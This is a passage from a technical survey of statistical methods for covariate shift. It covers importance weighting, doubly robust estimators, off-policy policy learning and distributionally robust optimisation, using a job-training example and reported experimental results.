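The usual remedies reduce the largest weights, which lowers variance but introduces some bias. Clipping replaces r(x) with a ceiling t wherever r(x) exceeds t. With a ceiling of 2, the long-term unemployed in the job-training example have a weight of 2 instead of 3. The effective sample size (now n·E_p[v]²/E_p[v²], since the new weights v no longer average 1) rises only from 472 to 501. The estimated future value of "offer to all" falls from −0.1 to −0.4, and that of "long only" from 0.9 to 0.6. The agency would still rank the two policies correctly, but it would underestimate what training does for the group that has grown most.

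Ma and colleagues set the ceiling at the square root of n·E_p[r²], so it rises with the number of records, n, and the bias disappears in large samples. With 1,000 job-training records, the ceiling would be about 46 and would not lower any weight.

Flattening raises r(x) to a power λ between 0, which ignores the shift, and 1, which applies the full weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this idea to Shimodaira as well. If λ is below 1, a model of the wrong form converges to the best fit for a population between the historical and the future one. The results for the straight-line model of training benefits are as follows.

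| Power λ | Predicted benefit (short, medium, long) | Groups trained | Future value | Worth of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.4, +0.4, −0.6 | Short, medium | −1.0 | 1,000 |
| ½ | +0.1, +0.2, +0.3 | All | −0.1 | 710 |
| 1 | −2.5, −0.5, +1.5 | Long | 0.9 | 472 |

The full weights perform best here because the calculation assumes unlimited data, so only bias matters. With a few dozen records, noise could easily reverse the sign of a prediction.

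The learner needs a way to choose the power. Ordinary cross-validation fits the model to part of the records and measures its error on the rest, which have the historical mix of cases. In the example, it would favour the unweighted line, whose mean squared error in the historical population is 3.2, against 13.1 for the fully weighted line. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out error by r(x) to estimate the future error. The figures become 7.4 for the unweighted line and 4.1 for the weighted one, so it would favour the weighted line. However, a few heavily weighted records dominate the error estimate, as they do the weighted fit, which makes the comparison noisy. A poor estimate of r(x) also distorts both the fit and the test.

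Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, propose fitting a linear model at several powers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averaging the fits instead of choosing a single power. They decide how much each fit counts by minimising the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the averaged predictions lie from those of the fully weighted fit, which has little bias in large samples but a lot of noise. The second penalises the noise that the averaged fit shares with the fully weighted one. Without this penalty, the fully weighted fit would receive all the weight in the average.

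Zhang and colleagues prove that if the linear model has the wrong form, the error of their average approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates as the samples grow. This requires r(x) to be bounded above and the error in estimating the ratios to become negligible relative to the error of the best average. They also prove that if the linear model is correct, a version whose penalty grows with the sample moves towards the unweighted fit, which is the most precise in that case.

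In simulations with 50 to 200 records and a model of the wrong form, the unweighted fit did particularly well when there were few records and the outcomes were noisy. Stronger weights did better relative to it as the noise fell.

Zhang and colleagues also used birth certificates from 2016 to predict birth weights in the United States in 2024. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table shows, in thousandths of a squared kilogram, how much each method's squared prediction error exceeded that of the best method in each repetition.

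| Records | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights | One power, by weighted cross-validation | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.17 | 14.23 | 14.21 | 11.00 | 10.31 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 3.49 | 3.47 | 2.34 | 2.17 |
| 150 | 1.13 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Fitting with full weights did worse than fitting with none at every sample size, and clipping the top tenth of the weights hardly helped. Averaging did best, but its advantage was small. With 200 records, it improved on the unweighted fit by about as much as removing a 20-gram error would. The relation between a mother's characteristics and her baby's weight may also have changed over the eight years, and none of these methods corrects for that.

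### Ratios without an upper bound

Much of the theory assumes either that r(x) has an upper bound or that the learner knows it exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their method first estimates a tamer quantity, the relative density ratio, which compares the future population with a mixture of both populations:

$$u(x)=\frac{q(x)}{(1-c)\,p(x)+c\,q(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{c\,r(x)+1-c},$$

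where c is the future population's share of the mixture. However large r(x) becomes, u(x) never exceeds 1/c. With c = ½, the job-training ratios of 1/6, 2 and 3 become about 0.29, 1.33 and 1.5, and a ratio of 99 becomes 1.98.

The method estimates u(x) with a version of kernel mean matching, clips the estimate slightly below 1/c, and converts it back with r = (1−c)u/(1−cu). The clipping is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors when u is near 1/c. With c = ½, raising u from 1.98 to 1.99 raises r from 99 to 199.

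Liu, Fan and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the number N of inputs from each population at the rate

$$N^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4k\right)}.$$

Here ι ≥ ½ measures the smoothness of u(x), and the moment E_p[r(x)ᵏ] must be finite. The theorem holds for any k above 2, but the bound shrinks as N grows only if k exceeds 4, so extremely large ratios must be quite rare. If all moments are finite, the rate can be made arbitrarily close to N^(−ι/(2ι+1)). At ι = ½, the least smooth case allowed, this is N^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many inputs.

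The estimated weights then go into a kernel regression on n records with outcomes. If all moments of r(x) are finite, the regression's error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to the best possible, n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s ≥ ½ measures the smoothness of the expected outcome, provided N grows at least as fast as n^(1+1/(2ι)). For the roughest ratios, N must grow as the square of n. Ignoring constants, 1,000 records with outcomes would require about a million inputs from each population. Liu, Fan and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that unlabelled text is abundant on the web, but few hospitals or employment agencies could meet it. The results also assume that the kernel model can represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes, and the paper leaves models of the wrong form to future work.

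### Adding a model of the outcomes

The weighted fit inherits any error in the estimated ratio. Doubly robust regression reduces this dependence by adding a preliminary model of the outcomes, f₀. The learner then chooses the final model f to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(f_0(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(f_0(x'_j)-f(x'_j)\big)^2.$$

The last term fits f to the predictions of the preliminary model f₀ for the future sample, as if they were real outcomes. The first term uses the weighted records to correct for mistakes in those predictions. If f₀ is right, the expected value of the bracket does not depend on f, so errors in the weights cause no bias. Mistakes in f₀ also cause no bias if the weights are right, because the two terms that contain f₀ then cancel on average. Doubly robust estimates of a policy's value use a similar idea but must also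 correct for the actions.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, give the first guarantees for this method in samples of limited size. With high probability, the excess squared error in the future population is at most of the order of

$$\|\hat r-r\|\cdot\|f_0-f^*\|+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\text{a term for the complexity of the model class},$$

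where f* is the true expected outcome and the double bars denote root-mean-square error in the historical population. Multiplying the two errors makes a large difference. If each shrinks at the slow rate n^(−1/4), their product shrinks at n^(−1/2). The comparable bound for plain weighting adds the error in the ratio instead of multiplying it, so the ratio estimate alone would have to reach n^(−1/2).

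These guarantees require that the model class contain f*, that outcomes and predictions stay within fixed limits, and that the estimated weights have an upper bound, though the true ratio need not have one. Under further smoothness conditions, and if the loss has a single minimum, Lee and Ma prove a faster rate, of order 1/n + 1/m, for models with a fixed number of parameters. This rate holds however inaccurate the preliminary estimates are. But the bound also contains the square of 1 plus the largest allowed weight, so allowing larger weights loosens it. The practical value of the faster rate is also uncertain, because a correct model with a fixed number of parameters may not need weights.

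### When a correct model makes weights unnecessary

If a model can represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes, the best fit is the truth itself, whichever population the learner averages over. Weights then have no bias to remove and only add noise. Shimodaira had shown that, in large samples, no weighted likelihood method beats the unweighted one for a correct parametric model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to methods of every kind. They prove that, up to a constant factor and with enough records, no method has a better worst-case error than ordinary maximum likelihood, which uses no future inputs at all. Its error is of the order of

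$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_q\,\mathcal I_p^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

Here 𝓘_p (the Fisher information) measures how precisely historical inputs determine the model's parameters, and 𝓘_q measures how much parameter errors affect future predictions. The result holds even if r(x) has no upper bound.

Weighting can greatly increase the error of a linear regression. Suppose the historical inputs are d independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the future population differs only in its means, μ. The trace is then d + ‖μ‖². For the shift in Mo and colleagues' two-input illustration, this is about 8, compared with 2 without the shift. If the outcome were linear in those inputs, the shift would make the unweighted fit's error about four times as large. The large-sample formula for the weighted fit gives an error about 230 times the unweighted fit's.

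Ma and colleagues find something similar for flexible curves. If r(x) is at most B and the kernel model can represent the true curve, unweighted kernel ridge regression has a near-optimal worst-case error, although that error grows with B. The method does not require the ratio itself, but it does require B, because the penalty on roughness should be weaker when the shift is larger. In one common family of kernels, the best penalty is proportional to B^(−1/3), so it halves when B rises from 1 to 8.

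A learner that instead imposes a fixed limit on roughness can do much worse under a shift, even if the limit is exactly right for the true curve. Ma and colleagues prove that clipped weights achieve near-optimal rates when r(x) has no upper bound but E_p[r²] is finite. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis from squared error to other losses, including those for classification and for predicting quantiles.

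Weighting becomes useful again when the model is wrong. Ge and colleagues show that unweighted maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer, while the weighted version converges to the best available fit. The weighted method has optimal worst-case error in some of these cases, although their proof uses specially constructed examples and requires an upper bound on r(x). Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that weights can matter even for flexible kernel models. If the model cannot represent the true function, for instance because the function has a sudden jump, the curve it converges to depends on the weights.

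In policy learning, a correct outcome model reduces the need for data on future inputs but does not remove it. An agency restricted to threshold rules, for example, must still know the future mix of applicants to choose among them, even if it knows the benefits of training exactly. A learner who is confident in the outcome model can therefore fit it without weights and use the future sample only to choose the policy.

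### Weights in neural networks

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a deep network to classify examples and weighted the two classes differently. The weights affected the network early in training, but their effect faded once the network had separated the positive from the negative examples.

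A likely reason is that a network flexible enough to fit every example can bring the loss on each one close to zero. Multiplying a loss of almost zero by 3 or by 1/6 changes little, so many different weights lead to much the same network. The network's predictions between the examples then depend mainly on its design and training. The experiment used one weight per class rather than a density ratio for each input, so it provides only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

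Later work gave this finding a theoretical basis but also qualified it. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2021) helped explain in theory why the weights' influence fades, but also proved an error bound for weighted networks that suggests the weights are beneficial. Tripuraneni and colleagues (2021) found that extra parameters can make an unweighted model more robust to covariate shift, though their analysis assumed that the true relationship is linear. Gogolashvili and colleagues see this as consistent with the theory for simpler models, since extra capacity brings a model closer to representing the true relationship. Their own results cover kernels that approximate very wide networks, and show that the weights still matter for these kernels when the model cannot represent the true relationship.

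The effect of the weights may also fade less with the records that policy learners use. Two patients with the same inputs and the same drug can have different outcomes, so a network that fits every record exactly is fitting noise. Practitioners usually prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. A network trained this way leaves some error on most records, so the weights can still influence the fit.

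Lee and Ma apply their doubly robust bound to networks whose parameters are limited in size, and obtain an error of order 1/√n plus 1/√m if the preliminary estimates are accurate enough. They again assume that the network can represent the true outcome function, so their result does not show how much weighting helps when the network cannot.

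## Correcting for changed inputs and changed actions together

The density ratio r(x) corrects for a change in who applies, but a new policy also changes how actions are assigned to applicants. The employment agency therefore needs the action weight w(a,x) = π(a|x)/π_b(a|x) as well.

Suppose the job-training records come from a trial that trained a random half of the applicants in every group. For simplicity, assume that untrained people have an average outcome of zero, so the average outcome of trained people equals the net benefit of training. Under "offer to all", trained applicants have an action weight of 1/½ = 2 and untrained applicants have a weight of zero. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes then depends on which weights the agency applies.

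| Weights | Policy and population that the average describes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Past practice, past applicants | 0.45 |
| w only | "Offer to all", past applicants | 0.9 |
| r only | Past practice, future applicants | −0.05 |
| r and w | "Offer to all", future applicants | −0.1 |

All four averages are correct, but only the last describes the policy and the people that the agency has to decide about. It follows from multiplying the distribution of the records by both weights, which turns p(x)π_b(a|x) into q(x)π(a|x):

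$$V_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_b}\big[r(x)\,w(a,x)\,y\big].$$

Two moderate weights can have a very large product. If past practice had trained only 10% of the long-term unemployed, their action weight under "offer to all" would be 10 and their density ratio 3, so each trained person would count 30 times. The ten such people in 1,000 records would represent 300 of every 1,000 future applicants.

### Three estimators of future value

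Let f(a,x) be the true expected outcome of action a for a case with inputs x, and let f̂ be a model of it fitted to the records. The simplest estimator averages the model's predictions over the m future inputs x′₁, …, x′ₘ:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_a\pi(a\mid x'_j)\,\hat f(a,x'_j).$$

The weighting estimator needs no outcome model. It averages the n recorded outcomes with estimated weights:

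$$\hat V_{\text{weight}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(a_i,x_i)\,y_i.$$

Kato and colleagues combine the two by using the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(a_i,x_i)\big[y_i-\hat f(a_i,x_i)\big].$$

Suppose the agency's model is right about the short-term and long-term unemployed but predicts an effect of −1 instead of −2 for the medium-term group. Averaging its predictions over the future shares gives "offer to all" a value of

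$$0.1\times 2+0.6\times(-1)+0.3\times 3=0.5,$$

so the agency would launch a harmful programme. Medium-term people make up 0.3 of the records, and the trial trained half of them. Their outcomes fall short of the prediction by 1 on average, so the correction is

$$0.3\times\tfrac12\times 2\times 2\times(-1)=-0.6.$$

The other groups add nothing on average, and the estimate returns to the true value of −0.1.

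Suppose the agency also misjudges the medium-term group's density ratio as 1.5 instead of 2. The correction shrinks to −0.45 and the estimate becomes 0.05. The remaining error of 0.15 is the model's error for the group (1) times the error in the ratio (0.5) times the group's historical share (0.3). With the same mistakes, the model alone would be off by 0.6 and weighting alone by 0.3.

A very bad outcome model can still make the doubly robust estimate worse than weighting alone. If the model predicted +1 for the medium-term group, the doubly robust estimate would be off by 3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Weighting alone would still be off by only 0.3, because it does not use the model.

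### How the usual doubly robust estimator fails

The standard doubly robust estimator, which contains w but not r, estimates the historical value. An analyst might average the predictions over future applicants but leave the correction term unchanged. The correction would then count the medium-term unemployed at their historical share, so with the faulty model it would be 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. The estimate would be 0.2 instead of −0.1.

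This estimator is right only if the outcome model is right, in which case the residuals average zero under any weights. Correct action weights no longer make up for a wrong outcome model, so the estimator is not doubly robust after a shift. Kato and colleagues warn that people still apply standard methods in this situation, for example when advertisers test a campaign in one region and then expand to regions with different customers.

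The loss matters most for randomised trials. Without a shift, a trial's known assignment probabilities guarantee that the estimate converges to the true value even if the outcome model is wrong. After a shift, the analyst still knows the action weight w(a,x) but has to estimate the covariate density ratio r(x). The corrected estimator converges to the true value if either the outcome model or the product r(x)w(a,x) is right, but randomisation alone does not guarantee that either one is.

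### The algorithm

A flexible model can fit the records so closely that it hides its own mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that memorises every outcome has residuals of zero, so the correction term vanishes and the estimate relies entirely on the model. Kato and colleagues prevent this with cross-fitting, which never uses a record to check a model fitted to that record:

1. Divide the historical records at random into K groups, and do the same with the future inputs.
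2. For each group, fit the density ratio, the past policy and the outcome model on all the other groups.
3. Put the group's own records and future inputs into the doubly robust formula, using those fits.
4. Average the K results.

Any method for comparing two samples of inputs can estimate the density ratio, and Kato and colleagues use a version of least-squares importance fitting. Cross-fitting also lets the analyst use complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, that older theory excluded. As in Lee and Ma's regression method, the error in the combined weights is multiplied by the error in the outcome model. If this product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimator is as precise as possible in large samples. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

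### How precise an estimate can be

With limited data, even a perfect method leaves some uncertainty. Kato and colleagues derive the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples (the efficiency bound). For n records and m future inputs, it is

$$B(\pi)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_b}\big[r(x)^2\,w(a,x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,a)\big]+\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}_q\big[v(x)\big],$$

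where v(x) = Σₐ π(a|x)f(a,x) is the expected outcome for a case with inputs x under the new policy.

The first term measures the effect of noise in the recorded outcomes. Because both weights are squared, a few people with large weights can dominate it. The second term comes from having only a sample of the future population. It is zero if the analyst knows the future distribution exactly or if the policy would produce the same expected outcome for everyone.

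Suppose the agency has 1,000 trial records and a list of 500 future applicants, and outcomes vary between similar people with a standard deviation of 10. For "offer to all", the first term is about 0.423 and the second about 0.011, so the standard error is about 0.66. A longer list of future applicants would barely reduce it. If only 10% of the long-term unemployed had received training in the past, the standard error would rise to about 1.07.

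To choose between "offer to all" and "long only", the agency must estimate the difference between their values, which is 1.0. The standard error of that estimate is at best about 0.70, so even with an ideal estimator the agency would pick the wrong policy about 8% of the time.

Knowing the past policy exactly does not lower the bound. Kato and colleagues find that weighting with the true assignment probabilities can even be less precise than weighting with estimated ones. Suppose a trial meant to train half of 100 long-term unemployed people but by chance trained 55. The true probability of 0.5 gives each trained person a weight of 2, for a combined weight of 110. The estimated probability of 0.55 gives them a combined weight of 100, which matches the number of people in the trial. Kato and colleagues caution that this advantage requires smoothness conditions that may fail in practice.

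Under similar conditions, the outcome model and the weighting estimator also reach the bound if they use classical kernel regression, which predicts an outcome by averaging nearby records. The doubly robust estimator is therefore not always more precise than they are in large samples. But it reaches the bound with many more kinds of model and tolerates some errors that would make the others inaccurate.

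### From estimates to policies

To learn a policy, the agency computes the doubly robust estimate for every policy in the class and chooses the highest. Kato and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2η and enough data, the chosen policy satisfies

$$\text{Regret}_q(\hat\pi)\le C\Big(\kappa(\Pi)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}\Big)\sqrt{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}B(\pi)}.$$

Here C is a constant and κ(Π) measures how many substantially different policies the class contains. A larger class gives the learner more chances to choose a policy that looks good only because its value was overestimated by chance. The last factor is the standard error for the policy that is hardest to evaluate, so including policies that choose rarely tried actions weakens the guarantee. Quadrupling the size of both samples halves the bound.

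The theorem covers deterministic policies with a finite number of actions, and it requires that the estimates of the density ratio, past policy and outcomes all converge faster than n^(−1/4). It does not specify how much data is enough.

### Experiments with induced shift

Kato and colleagues tested the method on classification datasets, which they converted to decision problems in the usual way. The action is the choice of class, and the reward is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. They drew 800 examples from each dataset and assigned 70% to the historical records and 30% to the future sample, with probabilities that depended on five of the inputs. The past policy followed a logistic regression classifier some of the time and chose at random otherwise.

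The table shows the average future reward of the learned policies over ten trials.

| Dataset | Random share of past policy | Doubly robust | Outcome model | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatImage | 30% | 0.723 | 0.658 | 0.423 |
| SatImage | 60% | 0.710 | 0.641 | 0.482 |
| SatImage | 100% | 0.652 | 0.465 | 0.460 |
| PenDigits | 30% | 0.683 | 0.507 | 0.241 |
| PenDigits | 60% | 0.678 | 0.445 | 0.252 |
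| PenDigits | 100% | 0.409 | 0.212 | 0.204 |

The doubly robust method also did best on a third dataset, Vehicle, but the weighting method in this test estimated the densities p and q separately and divided them, which is unreliable with many inputs. When Kato and colleagues used this weighting method to estimate the value of a fixed policy, its mean squared error was between 58 and 75 on SatImage and above 170,000 on Vehicle, although the true value lies between 0 and 1.

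A better weighting method, which estimates the density ratio directly, was used only in the tests with a fixed policy. The next table gives mean squared errors for past policies that were 30%, 60% and 100% random, in that order.

| Dataset | Doubly robust | Weighting, direct ratio | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatImage | 0.107, 0.096, 0.154 | 0.045, 0.093, 0.022 | 0.042, 0.134, 0.336 |
| PenDigits | 0.118, 0.110, 0.314 | 0.052, 0.056, 0.116 | 0.083, 0.220, 0.503 |
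| Vehicle | 0.029, 0.019, 0.037 | 0.568, 0.576, 0.233 | 0.038, 0.095, 0.213 |

Weighting with a direct ratio had a lower error than the doubly robust estimator in all six SatImage and PenDigits cases, most clearly on SatImage with a fully random past policy (0.022 against 0.154). Its error was far higher on Vehicle, and with only 300 examples it was also higher in all three SatImage cases. The doubly robust estimator was more dependable but not always accurate. Its error of 0.314 on PenDigits means the estimate was typically off by about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

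Kato and colleagues also tried dividing the weighted terms by the average inverse probability of the recorded actions, to limit the effect of extreme weights. With 800 examples, this reduced the error of the unstable weighting method to between 0.10 and 0.48, but made the doubly robust estimator worse in every case.

All of the methods used the future inputs, so the experiments compare ways of correcting for the shift but do not measure how much any of them improves on ignoring it.

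### The same correction from a sampling score

Liu and colleagues derive the same estimator by pooling the two samples. They define the sampling score s(x) as the probability that a pooled case with inputs x comes from the historical records. The density ratio is proportional to (1 − s(x))/s(x), as in the classifier method for estimating it. The learner first fits the outcome model, the past policy and the sampling score. It then adjusts a logistic or neural-network policy step by step to raise the doubly robust estimate of its value. The published algorithm does not use cross-fitting.

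Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the estimator's bias in which every term is the product of an error in the outcome model and an error in the combined weights, as in the job-training example. They also give an error bound for finite classes of policies, but as printed it only limits the learned policy's value to at most the best policy's value plus some error terms, which is true of any policy in the class. The same argument should prove the useful bound, that the learned policy's value is at least the best value minus those terms.

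The simulation uses 512 past records and 2,048 future cases. In the records, a coin flip decided who got the treatment. From the records to the future cases, the averages of the three inputs shift from (10, 3, 7) to (9, 4, 6), and their variances double. The table shows averages over 50 trials.

| Method | Future reward (standard deviation) | Shortfall from best unrestricted rule | Disagreement with that rule |
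|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 455.24 (0.32) | 40.62 | 0.45 |
| Weighting | 477.17 (29.38) | 18.69 | 0.33 |
| Doubly robust | 490.22 (0.85) | 5.49 | 0.09 |

The outcome model produced almost the same reward in every trial but disagreed with the best rule on nearly half the cases, so its problem was bias. Weighting had a smaller average shortfall, but its results varied greatly from trial to trial. The doubly robust method removed most of the bias and added little noise.

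For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used data on 1,994 American communities, treating New Jersey as the historical population and the other states as the future one. The doubly robust method achieved up to 27% more reward than the outcome model. The inputs were real, but they simulated the treatments and outcomes, so the relation between inputs and outcomes was the same everywhere by construction.

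### Allowing for some concept shift

Liu and colleagues also propose a sensitivity analysis for concept shift, in which the analyst assumes how the expected outcomes change and checks whether the learned policy changes. In the simplest version, the future expected outcome is ε₁f(1,x) with treatment and ε₀f(0,x) without it. The analyst relearns the policy for a range of ε₁ and ε₀ values.

Suppose a kind of patient scores 50 on a health scale with a drug and 48 without it. If outcomes with the drug are 5% lower in the new hospital (ε₁ = 0.95) and outcomes without it are unchanged (ε₀ = 1), these patients score 47.5 with the drug and 48 without it, so the best decision is now to withhold it. The drug remains the better choice as long as ε₁/ε₀ stays above 0.96. We cannot tell from the records whether it does, but a doctor might be able to judge whether a 4% change is plausible.

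Liu and colleagues' experiment is less informative than the method. They apparently set ε₁ and ε₀ to the same number and varied it from 0.1 to 1. Multiplying both outcomes by the same number scales every policy's value by that number, so the best policy stays the same. A harder test would multiply the two outcomes by different numbers.

### Falling back on a base prediction

All these methods become unreliable when a few records have very large weights. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that even weighted doubly robust estimates with cross-fitting remain sensitive to such weights. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024), Guo, Liu and colleagues change the outcome model so that it relies less on the records where there are few of them.

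Their method, robust regression, is a game between a predictor and an adversary. The adversary chooses how outcomes depend on inputs and actions so as to make the predictions as bad as possible for the future cases, but its choice must reproduce certain averages in the historical records. The predictor's best response is a compromise between what it learned from the records, g(a,x), and a base prediction μ₀ fixed in advance:

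$$\hat f(a,x)=\frac{c\,W\,g(a,x)+\mu_0/\sigma_0^2}{c\,W+1/\sigma_0^2},\qquad W=\frac{1}{r(x)\,w(a,x)}.$$

Here σ₀² is the variance of the base prediction, and the method fits c to the data. When a combination of inputs and action is rare in the records but common in the future, W is close to zero and the prediction is close to μ₀.

For example, suppose that in the records, training appears to bring the long-term unemployed a benefit of 3, and let μ₀ = 0 and c = σ₀² = 1. With a combined weight of 1, the prediction is 1.5. With the combined weight of 30 from the earlier example, it is about 0.1. The low prediction protects the agency from relying on a chance result among ten trained people, but it would hide the benefit if it really is 3. Guo and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded even when much of the future population has no counterpart in the records. For that part of the population,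 the bound is the error of the base prediction, so it depends on how well the analyst chose μ₀.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets in 1,260 conditions that combined different past policies, new policies and input shifts. They used each reward model alone, in a doubly robust estimator, and in one with normalised weights, and counted the best of the three results. The table shows in how many conditions each approach had the smallest error.

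| Approach | Known weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression using r and w | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression using w only | 372 | 690 |
| Ordinary outcome model | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression without either weight | 93 | 84 |
| Normalised weighting, no outcome model | 40 | 60 |

The two main versions of robust regression together won 979 conditions with known weights and 851 with estimated weights. The paper's headline figure of 72% is roughly the average of the two win rates. The 68% rate with estimated weights is more realistic, because a learner has to estimate them. Even 68% is somewhat optimistic, because the comparison picks the best of three estimators using the true answer, which a practitioner would not have.

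The most important result for a practitioner is that the two columns favour different versions. When Guo and colleagues knew the weights, including r in the reward model usually helped. When they had to estimate the weights, the version without r won more than four times as often as the version with it. They attribute this to the distribution of inputs being hard to estimate, usually harder than the past policy. But the version with both weights did relatively better as the shift in inputs grew.

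Extreme action weights can also cancel the benefit of a doubly robust correction. In tests where the inputs did not change, Guo and colleagues compared the robust reward model alone with a normalised doubly robust estimator built on it. When the past policy chose one action 91% of the time, the doubly robust version was better in 30 of 36 conditions. When it chose that action 99% of the time, each method was better in 18 of the 36.

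### When the records contain no comparable cases

All of these methods still need the two populations' inputs to overlap. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because the inputs may not overlap when the populations differ greatly.

The gap can be large even when the populations have the same average. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which the trial's only input ranged from −1 to 1 while the target population followed a standard normal distribution. About 32% of that population lies outside the trial's range, and methods that do not extrapolate cannot estimate the effect there.

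One response is to restrict the policy to what the records cover. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) studies past policies that never took certain actions in certain cases. It compares removing those actions, predicting their outcomes with a model, and limiting the learner to policies that rarely choose them. The paper favours the last because it controls the risk explicitly, produces good policies and is easy to implement.

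That approach works when the records contain at least one action for the case. It cannot help with the school leavers from the earlier example, who make up 20% of future applicants but do not appear in the records. The agency can choose a default for them and use the learned policy only for the other applicants. When medical care has changed and retraining is impossible, *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* similarly recommends that doctors use the policy only for the kinds of patients about whom the trial provides strong evidence.

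Analysts can also change the population they study. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes doing this for only some inputs. For example, an analyst might match a hospital's mix of ages but keep the trial's narrower range of kidney function. This keeps the study population closer to the hospital's patients than discarding cases would, but the result still describes a different population from the one the hospital will treat.

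If the agency must decide about everyone, it can calculate a range instead of a single value. Suppose the effect of training a school leaver lies somewhere between −5 and +5, and "offer to all" has a value of −0.1 among the other 80% of applicants. Its value for the whole population is then between −1.08 and 0.92, which is too wide a range to settle the decision. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that outcomes change smoothly between similar cases. The effect on the short-term unemployed is +2, so if the effect on school leavers differs from that by at most 1, it lies between 1 and 3, and the agency should train them. This conclusion depends entirely on the smoothness assumption, which the agency cannot test with its records.

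The agency could also have a caseworker decide for school leavers. An interview may reveal things that the recorded inputs omit, such as whether an applicant already has a job offer. But the caseworker has no past outcomes for school leavers either, so deferring helps only if the extra information or the caseworker's general experience leads to better decisions than a default rule would.

The agency can fill the gap directly by collecting data. Suppose it randomly trains 50 of the first 100 school leavers and compares their outcomes with those of the other 50. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the estimated effect has a standard error of 2. If the true effect were +5 or −5, the estimate would have the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. Before any of these outcomes are available, assigning training by coin flip gives the best guaranteed regret for this group, so running the experiment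 does not worsen that guarantee.

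## Optimising for the worst plausible population

Reweighting requires a sample of future inputs. An employment agency may not have one, for example if it must publish its eligibility rule before anyone applies. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) points out that when two populations differ in an unknown way, nobody can estimate the best rule for the new one. The agency can still use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to look for a rule that does tolerably well across a range of populations.

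### The max-min problem

Let b_π(x) = π(1|x)τ(x), the expected net benefit of policy π for applicants with inputs x, compared with offering them nothing. The agency solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{q:\,D(q,p)\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_q[b_\pi(x)],$$

where D measures how far a population q lies from the historical population p. The populations within the radius δ form the uncertainty set. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the least favourable population in the set, and the outer maximum then picks the policy that does best in its own least favourable population. The treatment effect τ(x) stays fixed throughout, so only the mix of applicants varies. With δ = 0 the set contains only the historical population, and the problem becomes ordinary policy learning.

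The weighting identity gives E_q[b_π(x)] = E_p[r(x)b_π(x)], so the inner problem is to find the density ratio r(x) under which the policy performs worst. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) therefore describes DRO as importance weighting without a known target.

A density ratio can only reweight cases in the records, so the sets below do not protect the school leavers. Wasserstein sets can include such new cases. Wang and colleagues use sets in which the responses change instead of the inputs, and other sets let both change.

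### What each uncertainty set permits

Three measures of distance are common, and each limits the density ratio in a different way.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) set, named after a measure from finance, contains the populations in which no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common as it was among past applicants. This means r(x) ≤ 1/α everywhere. The worst of these populations is the fraction α of past applicants who benefit least from the policy, and the worst-case value is their average benefit. Here α replaces the radius, and a smaller α means a larger set.

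The chi-squared set limits the average squared ratio. Its condition is ½E_p[(r(x) − 1)²] ≤ δ, or equivalently E_p[r(x)²] ≤ 1 + 2δ. This average also determines the effective sample size, so the set contains exactly those populations for which 1,000 reweighted records would have an effective sample size of at least 1,000/(1 + 2δ).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) set requires E_p[r(x) log r(x)] ≤ δ. Because a logarithm grows slowly, it lets a rare group's share increase much more than the other two sets do.

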